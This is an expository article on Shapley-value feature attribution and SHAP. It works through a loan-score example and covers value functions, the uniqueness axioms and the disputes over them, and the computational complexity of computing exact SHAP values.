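# Shapley-Value Feature Attribution and SHAP

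## Treating a prediction as a cooperative game

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. It divides one output, such as the score that a bank's model assigns to a loan applicant, among the model's inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to measure what a game is worth to each player. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the Shapley value to model outputs under the name SHAP, though others had done much the same before them.

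Explanations of this type are called feature attributions. They assign one signed number to each feature, or input to the model, such as an applicant's income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as distributing credit or blame for a prediction. It distinguishes attribution from causal analysis, which concerns how the prediction would change if somebody altered the feature from outside. Most attribution methods only compare a prediction with some reference, and their numbers are causal only under further assumptions about how the data arose.

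Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the output moves fails to give such numbers when either of two features alone would determine the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". The result is 1, and it is still certain to be 1 if either input is hidden. Each input therefore gets zero, which leaves the result unexplained.

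The problem is common in real data too. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier on a standard data set of personal attributes and incomes. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, randomly replacing any single feature had no influence on the classification. Features often matter only in combination, so an attribution has to account for groups of them. Cooperative game theory already had a way to do that.

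### Players, coalitions and the Shapley formula

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. This number is what the members of S can earn together without the other players. All the players together earn v(N), and they need a rule for sharing it.

A prediction can be treated as a cooperative game in which the features are the players. A coalition S is a subset of features treated as known, with the rest treated as absent, and its value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Game theorists usually set the value of the empty coalition to zero, but a model has some average output, v(∅), even when no features are known. The amount divided among the features is therefore v(N) − v(∅), where v(N) is the prediction with all features known.

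Shapley's rule pays each player for what that player adds. If player i joins coalition S, the coalition's value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. This amount depends on who is already there. Datta and colleagues picture the players entering a room one after another in random order, each receiving the marginal contribution made on entry. The Shapley value is the average payment over all n! orders:

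φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ), where P is the set of players who enter before i.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Many orders repeat the same comparison, because the sequence of players before i makes no difference to v(P), and neither does the sequence of those after. A given coalition S can enter ahead of i in |S|! sequences, where |S| is its number of members, and the remaining players can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders accordingly produces the subset form of the same quantity:

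φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The factorials give every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 the same total weight, 1/n, and divide that weight equally among the coalitions of that size. Other weightings are possible, but Shapley proved that only this one satisfies a short list of axioms.

### A loan score worked by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the model

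f = 10 + 40·x1·x2 + 20·x3,

where x1 is 1 for an applicant with a steady job, x2 is 1 for one with no missed payments, and x3 is 1 for one with savings. Otherwise each is 0. The three features are independent and each is 1 for half of all applicants. The job and the payment record earn their 40 points only together, while savings are worth 20 points to anybody.

The applicant whose score we want to explain has all three features, (1,1,1), and scores 70. We find a coalition's value by keeping its features, the known ones, at 1 and averaging the score over the others. An unknown x3 contributes 20·½ = 10 on average. If x1 and x2 are both unknown, the chance that both equal 1 is ¼.

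| Known features | Expected score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 + 40·¼ + 20·½ | 30 |
| x1 | 10 + 40·½ + 20·½ | 40 |
| x2 | 10 + 40·½ + 20·½ | 40 |
| x3 | 10 + 40·¼ + 20 | 40 |
| x1, x2 | 10 + 40 + 20·½ | 60 |
| x1, x3 | 10 + 40·½ + 20 | 50 |
| x2, x3 | 10 + 40·½ + 20 | 50 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 10 + 40 + 20 | 70 |

The features share 70 − 30 = 40 points. Three players can enter in six orders, and each row below lists the rise in value as each player enters.

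| Order of entry | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The subset form gives the same result. The coalitions without x1 are the empty one, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}, with weights ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, so φ1 = ⅓·10 + ⅙·20 + ⅙·10 + ⅓·20 = 15.

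The attributions 15, 15 and 10 add up to 40. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and the SHAP literature also calls it local accuracy. Simpler schemes lack it. Hiding one feature at a time from the full set lowers the prediction by 20, 20 and 10 points, a total of 50, because the joint effect of the job and the payment record is counted twice. Revealing one feature at a time to an empty coalition raises the prediction by 10 points each time, a total of 30, which leaves 10 points unassigned.

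Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived the same numbers in a way that shows what each one includes. They first split the total into contributions from single features and from interactions, where an interaction is whatever a group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. Then they divided each interaction equally among its members and proved that the result is always the Shapley value. In the loan model, each feature alone contributes 10. The job and the payment record together raise the score from 30 to 60, which is 10 more than their separate contributions, and no other group adds anything extra. Each of the two therefore gets 10 + 5 = 15. An applicant who sees only "steady job: 15" can't tell that 5 of those points depend on the payment record.

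### What a model does without a feature

A workshop can still earn a measurable amount with one worker missing, but the loan formula has no output until all three inputs are filled in. Most models also need every input, so v(S) is undefined until the analyst chooses a rule for the absent features.

One possible rule is to train a separate model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it with a colleague in 2009 but gave it up a year later because it requires the original training data and ties the explanation to the learning algorithm. It also explains one model by the behaviour of many others. The usual rules keep the model fixed and fill in values for the absent features. In the formulas below, x is the input to explain, x_S is its known part, X is a random case from the data, and X_R is that case's values for the absent features R.

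The fixed-baseline value function gives absent features the values they have in one chosen reference input r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_R)

The interventional value function draws absent features from the data regardless of the known ones and averages the model's output:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The conditional value function draws absent features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

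In practice, the interventional draws come from a background dataset, which is a set of reference rows that the analyst supplies. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) proves that the interventional and conditional versions coincide when the features are independent, so the loan table is correct under both. The two can differ widely when features are correlated, and researchers disagree about which to use.

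Even when features are uncorrelated, the choice of reference can change an explanation. Suppose the same applicant is compared with a fixed baseline of (0,0,0), a person with no steady job, a missed payment and no savings. The baseline scores 10, which leaves 60 points to share. Each feature receives 20, so savings now count as much as the job. If the baseline is instead (1,0,0), a person with a steady job but a missed payment and no savings, the attributions become 0 for the job, 40 for the payment record and 20 for savings. Each result is correct for its reference. The job receives 0 in the second comparison because both people have one, so it can't explain the difference between their scores.

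Sundararajan and Najmi see a use for being able to choose the baseline. A lender explaining a refusal could choose one that matches the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the explanation attributes the refusal only to the others. They concede that someone has to pick the baseline and keep it in mind when interpreting the attributions, and that often no choice is compelling.

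### Linear models

For a linear model, f(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, the whole calculation collapses into one line. Under the interventional value function an absent feature i contributes its weight times its average, wᵢ·E[Xᵢ]. Once the feature is known, the contribution becomes wᵢ·xᵢ, and no other term moves. The marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and averaging changes nothing:

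φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

The attribution is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, so a feature gets zero if the applicant is average on it, however large its weight. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, work through f = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At the input (½, ⅓) the attributions are 1 and −1. They cancel, so the prediction equals the model's average, 4. The same rule applies to savings in the loan model, since x3 enters that formula on its own. Its attribution is 20·(1 − ½) = 10.

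Lundberg and Lee mistakenly give the starting value φ0 for a linear model as the intercept b. It should be the average prediction, b + Σ wᵢ·E[Xᵢ], because otherwise φ0 and the attributions don't add up to the prediction.

### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley's 1953 paper sought a way for game theory to value the prospect of having to play a game, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, lists economic and political models among the later applications. Statisticians came to the idea through regression, where correlated predictors make it hard to say how much each one matters. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), traces averaging over all orders of predictors to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who were not thinking of game theory. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*,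 reinvented the method from the Shapley value. Their Shapley regression values divide up a regression's fit to a whole data set, which is a different task from explaining one prediction.

The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with introducing Shapley values for single predictions. In that paper, they filled in absent features by treating every possible value as equally likely. Their 2013 article defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, then assumed independent features in order to compute it. Datta, Sen and Zick arrived at a similar calculation with a different goal, which was to produce transparency reports for people whom an algorithm had turned down for credit or a job. Their framework, Quantitative Input Influence, also covers questions about groups, such as which inputs produce a gap in approval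 rates between men and women.

Lundberg and Lee's contribution was partly one of organisation. In a short precursor of November 2016, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, they called their numbers expectation Shapley values; the name SHAP came the following year. The 2017 paper treats an explanation as a small model in its own right, of the form

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn,

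where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee call every method whose explanations have this form an additive feature attribution method, and they place six earlier methods in the class. Three use Shapley values already: Shapley regression values (which they restate for single predictions), Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and Quantitative Input Influence. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around the input in question. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network, distributing the difference between the output and the output for a reference input, and layer-wise relevance propagation is, on their account, DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero.

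Methods in this class have fairly little in common. As Sarpong and Commey point out, they share the form of g but calculate the coefficients differently, and the coefficients are all that a user sees. The form is also limited because a sum of separate terms cannot represent an interaction, so the Shapley value has to divide the interaction among the features involved. For the loan applicant, g(z) = 30 + 15·z1 + 15·z2 + 10·z3, which gives the correct 70 when all three features are present. When only the steady job is known, it gives 45, but the coalition's actual value is 40.

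Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values satisfy three desirable properties within this class, and on that basis proposed SHAP values as the common standard. They defined SHAP values as Shapley values under the conditional value function, but mostly computed them by assuming that features are independent. This assumption in effect replaces the conditional value function with the interventional one, and the name SHAP has since been used for both quantities.

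## What the Shapley axioms prove and leave open

Lundberg and Lee based their case for SHAP on a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only the Shapley value satisfies a few conditions on how to share a game's total. Shapley proved the first such theorem in 1953. Papers on explanation usually state his conditions as four axioms, in which φᵢ(v) is the amount player i receives in game v.

| Axiom | Formal condition | In plain words |
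|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅) | The payments add up to the whole amount to be shared. |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) | Two players who always add the same amount receive the same. |
| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 | A player who never changes anything receives nothing. |
| Additivity | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) | If we add two games together, each player receives the sum of the two payments. |

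Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, motivate the axioms with an analogy to salaries. A company pays out its whole gain, equally productive employees earn the same, and an employee who does no work earns nothing. Someone who works at two companies earns the sum of the two salaries, and neither salary depends on performance at the other company.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

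The proof splits a game into pieces so simple that the axioms leave no choice about how to share them. For any non-empty group T, the unanimity game u_T pays 1 to a coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. Any game is a sum of such pieces, each multiplied by some number c_T:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ N of c_T · u_T(S)

We find the coefficients from the smallest groups upwards. Each c_T is v(T) minus v(∅) minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside T. This formula gives each coefficient a single value, so each game splits up in exactly one way.

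Now consider a single piece, c_T · u_T. Players outside T never change its value, so they get zero by the null-player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to c_T. Each member therefore gets c_T/|T|. The constant v(∅) pays nobody, because every player is a null player in a game with a constant value. Additivity then combines the pieces:

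φᵢ = Σ over all T containing i of c_T / |T|

No other rule can satisfy all four axioms. Shapley's average over orders satisfies them, so it must be this same rule written as a different formula. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a version of the proof based on one Dubey published in 1975.

The coefficients, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends, are the interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided equally. In the loan-score example, they are 10 for each single feature, 10 for the pair of job and payment record, and zero for every other group. The job therefore again receives 10 + 10/2 = 15.

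### Young's theorem and the version for SHAP

In the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), which he developed into a 1985 article, Young replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with one condition, strong monotonicity. It requires that if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, then φᵢ(v) is at least as large as φᵢ(w). Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this condition.

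His proof also uses unanimity games. If a player's contributions are identical in two games, monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's payment is identical too. We can therefore delete any piece whose group excludes a player without changing that player's payment. To find the job's share in the loan example, we delete the pieces for the payment record alone and for savings alone. This leaves 10 for the job and 10 for the pair, a total of 20. The job's own piece excludes the payment record, so the payment record receives what it would get from the pair alone, which is 5 by symmetry and efficiency. Savings now contribute nothing and receive nothing, so the job gets the remaining 15.

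Young noted that this argument needs only the case of equal contributions, a condition he considered "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself". Additivity then follows without being assumed.

Lundberg and Lee applied this theorem to models. Their local accuracy property is efficiency, and their consistency property is Young's monotonicity. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Missingness, their third property, gives zero attribution to any feature missing from the input, and has no effect when all features are present. They left out symmetry because they believed consistency implied it.

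Monotonicity doesn't imply symmetry, even when the attributions must add up to the total, as van Batenburg showed in his bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025). His counterexample gives each feature its marginal contribution in one fixed order. For the loan applicant, the order job, payment record, savings gives them 10, 20 and 10. These amounts add up to 40, and each is one of the feature's own marginal contributions, so it can't fall when all of them rise. Yet the job and the payment record are interchangeable and receive different amounts.

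Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, but the fixed-order rule violates neither. Restoring symmetry as an axiom is enough to fix the theorem, as van Batenburg proves. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) still repeats the error, listing symmetry as an extra property that the uniqueness result doesn't need.

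### Consistency in two small trees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, made the practical case for consistency with two decision trees that score a patient's risk from two symptoms. Model A gives 80 for both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10, so it gives 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20 for Model A and 25 for Model B.

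The comparison is with the Saabas method, the only earlier tree-specific method they knew of for explaining single predictions. The method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. Model A splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected output goes from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split. Model B splits on cough first, and the expected output goes from 25 to 50 at that split and then to 90 at the fever split.

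| Method | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

In Model A, cough adds 20 points if fever is unknown and 40 if it is known. In Model B, it adds 25 and 45. Cough adds more in Model B in both cases, yet its Saabas value drops from 40 to 25. Fever's Saabas value doubles, even though in both models fever adds 20 points if cough is unknown and 40 if it is known. SHAP averages the two contributions, so cough's value rises from 30 to 35 and fever's stays at 30.

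The Saabas method uses a single order, as van Batenburg's rule does, but the tree determines it. The feature later on the path gets the credit for the joint effect, so restructuring the tree can move credit from one feature to another. An analyst comparing two versions of a model would see changes that come only from the order of the splits. However, the consistency axiom doesn't limit which way a feature's attribution moves if its contribution rises for some coalitions and falls for others.

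### The choice of game

The uniqueness theorem applies to a game that somebody has already defined. In the previous section, comparing the loan applicant with the average applicant and with two fixed baselines gave attributions of (15, 15, 10), (20, 20, 20) and (0, 40, 20), all of which satisfy every axiom. Once the game is fixed, the theorem still rules out some methods, such as the Saabas method, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". But a lender can't use the theorem to choose which of the three explanations to send. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the axioms govern how to aggregate the values of coalitions, and that no method of aggregation can correct a badly chosen value function.

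The axioms also constrain games, but users are likely to read them as guarantees about models. Suppose that 80% of applicants have a steady job and everything else in the loan example stays the same. The formula still treats x1 and x2 identically, and the applicant still has a 1 for both. But having a job is now less surprising, so learning about it adds only 4 points to the empty coalition, while learning about the payment record adds 16. The attributions become 6 for the job and 18 for the payment record. This doesn't violate symmetry, because the two features are no longer interchangeable in the game. Similarly, a feature that the model never uses can receive credit under the conditional value function if it is correlated with one the model uses.

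One response is to write axioms for the choice of value function too. Sundararajan and Najmi state theirs as conditions on the model and use them to support the fixed-baseline value function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) puts conditions on the value function and derives a different one, which depends on both the model's output and how common the input is in the data. Each result is unique given its axioms, so the disagreement is now about which axioms to accept.

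### The dispute over additivity

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify for explanations. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null-player axiom. People can add their payoffs from two games, as when someone earns two salaries, but the sum of two games has no obvious meaning when the players are features.

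Additivity has a meaning when the model is itself a sum. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and additivity guarantees that the forest's attributions are the average of the trees' attributions. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) makes this point for linear ensembles in general. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models, depends on this property. Sundararajan and Najmi argue more generally that because an attribution forces a model into a sum of separate terms, it should at least preserve any such structure the model already has.

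Kumar and colleagues point out that, without the axiom, a rule could give null players nothing and divide the total equally among all the others. Each feature in the loan example would then get 13⅓ points. They concede that this rule would be useless for a linear model, because every feature that contributed anything would get the same amount, but they object that the Shapley value splits products equally in the same way. For f = x1·x2, with independent features that average zero and the input (3, 100), a coalition that lacks either factor has an expected output of zero, so each factor gets half of the 300. The equal split is a reasonable explanation of the difference from the average, since neither factor changes the expected output without the other. It would mislead somebody who wanted to change the output, because adding 1 to the first factor raises the output by 100 and adding 1 to the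 second raises it by 3.

Young's theorem implies that a rule that keeps efficiency and symmetry but isn't additive must violate monotonicity somewhere, because it can't be the Shapley value. The equal-split rule does so in the loan example. If savings were worth 40 points instead of 20, there would be 50 points to share, and the job would get 16⅔. Reducing savings to 20 points again lowers the job's share to 13⅓, although the job contributes the same as before. Critics of additivity therefore have to argue against consistency too, or give up another axiom.

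Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, give up efficiency as well. They test a ranking by adding players in order from the top and summing the coalition's values after each addition. They construct two four-player games in which ranking by Shapley value gives the highest possible sum, but when they add the games together, it gives the lowest. They also prove that changing a game with three or more players can change the best ranking without changing the Shapley values. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since every attribution rule reduces the 1,024 coalition values of ten features to ten numbers. The two-game example is a more serious problem, but only for users who want a ranking.

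### Dropping efficiency or symmetry

Without efficiency, many rules become possible. Hiding one feature at a time, which assigned 50 points instead of 40 in the loan example, satisfies the other three axioms, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) observes. So does the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power and gives every coalition equal weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

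For the loan applicant, the job's four marginal contributions are 10, 20, 10 and 20, which average 15. The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree on all three features because no interaction in the model involves more than two features. They differ if the model adds 60 points only when three features are all present. Each feature's Shapley value is then 20, but its Banzhaf value is 15, because only one of the four coalitions it could join contains both of the others. The Banzhaf values sum to 45, which leaves 15 points unassigned.

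The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player receives the sum of what the two received before. The Shapley value lacks this property, and if an analyst merged two of those three features, their joint share would fall from 40 to 30 points.

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, recommend Banzhaf values for tree models because they found them faster to compute and less prone to rounding error than Shapley values. On three of their four data sets, both methods ranked the 20 most important features in the same order. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also describes the rankings as often similar. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) explains that ranking features doesn't require efficiency, since multiplying all the Shapley values by the same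 positive number breaks efficiency but leaves the order unchanged.

The argument for efficiency is that people often use the attributions as amounts. An insurer who tells a customer how much each feature added to a premium needs the parts to add up to the bill. Il Idrissi and colleagues doubt that the other axioms justify much in this setting, but they consider efficiency essential because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. But a correct total doesn't settle what each part means. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique from statistics, questions whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important.

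Symmetry is easier to defend as a default. When Lundberg and colleagues showed Model A to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough, the most common answer was an equal split. Without symmetry, an analyst can give some orders of entry more weight than others. Any such weighting still satisfies efficiency, because the contributions in each order already add up to the total. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that equal weights are the maximum-entropy choice, so they assume the least about the order.

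When the analyst knows that some features cause others, *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes using only the orders in which the known causes enter before their effects. If a lender believed that a steady job helps people keep up their payments, it would keep the three orders in which the job precedes the payment record. The attributions would then be 10 for the job, 20 for the payment record and 10 for savings, the same as under van Batenburg's fixed order. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst claims to know about causes. Here, a single causal assumption moves 5 of the 40 points from the job to the payment record.

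## The cost of computing exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The loan-score example has three features and therefore 8 coalitions. A model with 20 features has 1,048,576, and one with 30 has about 1.07 billion. Evaluating each coalition can also take many calls to the model, because the interventional value function averages over a background dataset. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million calls for 20 features and 107 billion for 30.

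The standard Python package for SHAP includes an optimised routine that goes through every coalition. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, ran it on neural networks with 100 background rows. It took 4 and 9 seconds on the two smallest problems, but ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor for every problem with more than about a million coalitions.

Some models have a shortcut, such as the one-line formula for linear models. Researchers use complexity theory to work out which ones do. In this field, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem of counting the solutions to an easily checked condition, such as counting the combinations of yes/no inputs that make a logical formula true. A problem is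 NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem of deciding whether any such solution exists. Neither kind has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which few researchers believe.

### As hard as averaging the model

By efficiency, the prediction minus the sum of the attributions is the model's average prediction, which in the loan example is 70 − 40 = 30. If a model outputs only 1 for yes or 0 for no, this average is the fraction of possible inputs it accepts. Suppose the lender approves every score of at least 50, which requires both a steady job and a clean payment record. For the applicant with all three features, the output is 1 and the attributions are ⅜, ⅜ and 0. Subtracting them from 1 leaves ¼, so the lender would approve a quarter of the 8 possible applicants, or 2. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) give a general formula for this count in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based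 Explanations*, so computing SHAP values exactly is at least as hard as counting the inputs a model accepts.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved the converse for independent features. If we can compute a model's average output quickly, we can compute its SHAP values with only polynomial extra work. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, for any model.

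The proof uses the fact that a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size. To find the attribution of feature i, we therefore need only the sum m_k of its marginal contributions to all coalitions of size k, for each k. With n other features, k ranges from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 unknown sums.

To find them, we alter the data. We choose a number z ≥ 0 and, for each of the other features independently, use the applicant's own value with probability z/(1 + z) and an ordinary random draw otherwise. This amounts to picking a random coalition of known features, in which coalition S comes up with probability z^|S|/(1 + z)ⁿ. Let E_z be the average gain from learning feature i under the altered distribution. Then

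(1 + z)ⁿ · E_z = m₀ + m₁·z + m₂·z² + … + mₙ·zⁿ

The left side requires only two averages of the model, one with feature i known and one with it unknown. Each choice of z gives one linear equation, and n + 1 different choices always determine the sums.

For the job in the loan example, the other features are the payment record and savings, so n = 2 and three values of z are enough.

| z | Chance of a yes for each other feature | Average score, job known | Average score, job unknown | Gain E_z | (1 + z)² · E_z |
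|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | ¾ | 55 | 40 | 15 | 60 |
| 2 | ⅚ | 60 | 43⅓ | 16⅔ | 150 |

The equations are m₀ = 10, m₀ + m₁ + m₂ = 60 and m₀ + 2m₁ + 4m₂ = 150, so m₀ = 10, m₁ = 30 and m₂ = 20. With the Shapley weights ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓, these sums again give the job a value of 15.

The method saves no computation for three features, but for 30 it takes 60 averages per feature, or 1,800 in all, instead of a billion coalition values. It also works for features with more than two values, because it depends only on whether each feature has the applicant's value.

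*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) extends the result to every attribution rule that weights coalitions by size alone. The Banzhaf value needs only the two averages in the row for z = 1, where each other feature is known half the time and every coalition is equally likely. This takes less work but is still hard, since the model's average can also be computed from Banzhaf values. Hiding one feature at a time from the full set avoids this hardness because it never averages over more than one feature.

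### Models with a fast average

When features are independent, a linear model's average is its output at the average input. For a decision tree, we multiply the probabilities along each path, weight the value at the end of the path by that product, and add up the weighted values. If an ensemble sums or averages the scores of many trees, we can average each tree separately. SHAP values for all these models therefore take polynomial time to compute.

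*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a broad class of logical models with a more direct algorithm. In its example, a circuit accepts a conference paper that follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or, lacking one, both a new framework and nice applications. The circuit is decomposable because the inputs to each AND share no features, so their probabilities multiply. It is deterministic because the OR's two alternatives can't both hold, so their probabilities add. If each feature is present half the time, the chance of acceptance is ½ · (½ + ½·½·½) = 5/16. Decision trees can be rewritten as circuits of this kind, but dropping either property makes computing SHAP values #P-hard.

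Logistic regression is a more surprising hard case. It puts a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If the curve is steep, it acts as a threshold, and averaging the output amounts to counting the combinations of features that pass it. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing this average is #P-hard even when every feature is an independent coin toss, and the same holds for neural networks built from such units. SHAP values are easy to compute if the analyst explains the log-odds instead of the probability, because the log-odds are a weighted sum and the one-line formula for linear models applies.

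### Dependent features

The equivalence between computing SHAP values and computing averages holds only for independent features. Van den Broeck and colleagues examined a case without independence, using the conditional value function with a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others and nothing else connects them. Their model outputs that one feature, so its average is easy to compute, but deciding whether the feature's SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. Every other feature is evidence about the one the model outputs, and each coalition supplies a different amount of evidence.

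Exact SHAP values are still hard to compute when the distribution comes directly from the rows of a data set. The conditional value of a coalition is then the average output over the rows that match the applicant on the coalition's features, which takes one pass through the data to compute. But combining these values into SHAP values is #P-hard for any class of models that includes those that use a single feature. The fast tree algorithms are consistent with this result because they compute other quantities.

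The interventional value function avoids the problem for some models. If the background distribution is a single row, every feature has a fixed value, so the features are independent. We can therefore apply the averaging method to each row separately and average the attributions. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that interventional Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and summed tree ensembles. Their proof covers distributions given by data rows and by hidden Markov models, a wider family in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features.

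They also proved that the way an ensemble combines its trees matters. If the trees decide by majority vote, computing SHAP values is NP-hard even with a single fixed baseline. The proof turns a logical formula with m conditions into m trees, each of which votes yes only if its condition holds, and adds m − 1 trees that always vote no. A yes majority then requires every condition to hold, so computing the SHAP values is as hard as finding out whether the formula can be true.

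Computing exact Shapley values for sigmoid networks is hard even with a fixed baseline. A steep sigmoid unit can approximate a weighted vote, and determining whether a voter is a null player, one whose vote never changes the outcome, is already hard.

The following table collects the results.

| Model | Independent features | Naive Bayes, conditional | Data rows, conditional | Data rows, interventional |
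|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, decision trees, summed tree ensembles | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard | polynomial |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuits | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard | polynomial |
| Majority-vote tree ensembles | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Logistic regression (probabilities), sigmoid networks | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard |

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, strengthened the polynomial results in the first row by showing that many processors working in parallel can compute these interventional values in time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. They also studied binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. For these networks, the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, but for any fixed width it can be solved in polynomial time, however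 many layers there are.

### Exact values in practice

A hardness result means that no algorithm is fast on every model in a class, but an analyst's model may be much easier than the worst one. Boetius and colleagues take advantage of this by sorting coalitions into groups and bounding a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition in a group at once. They compute these bounds with methods from neural-network verification, which prove upper and lower limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. Then they split the groups with the loosest bounds and repeat.

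In the loan example, the job's marginal contributions all lie between 10 and 20, so its SHAP value does too. If we split the coalitions by whether they contain the payment record, the job contributes 20 in every coalition of one group and 10 in every coalition of the other. Each group has half the weight, so the SHAP value is exactly 15, and we don't need to consider savings separately.

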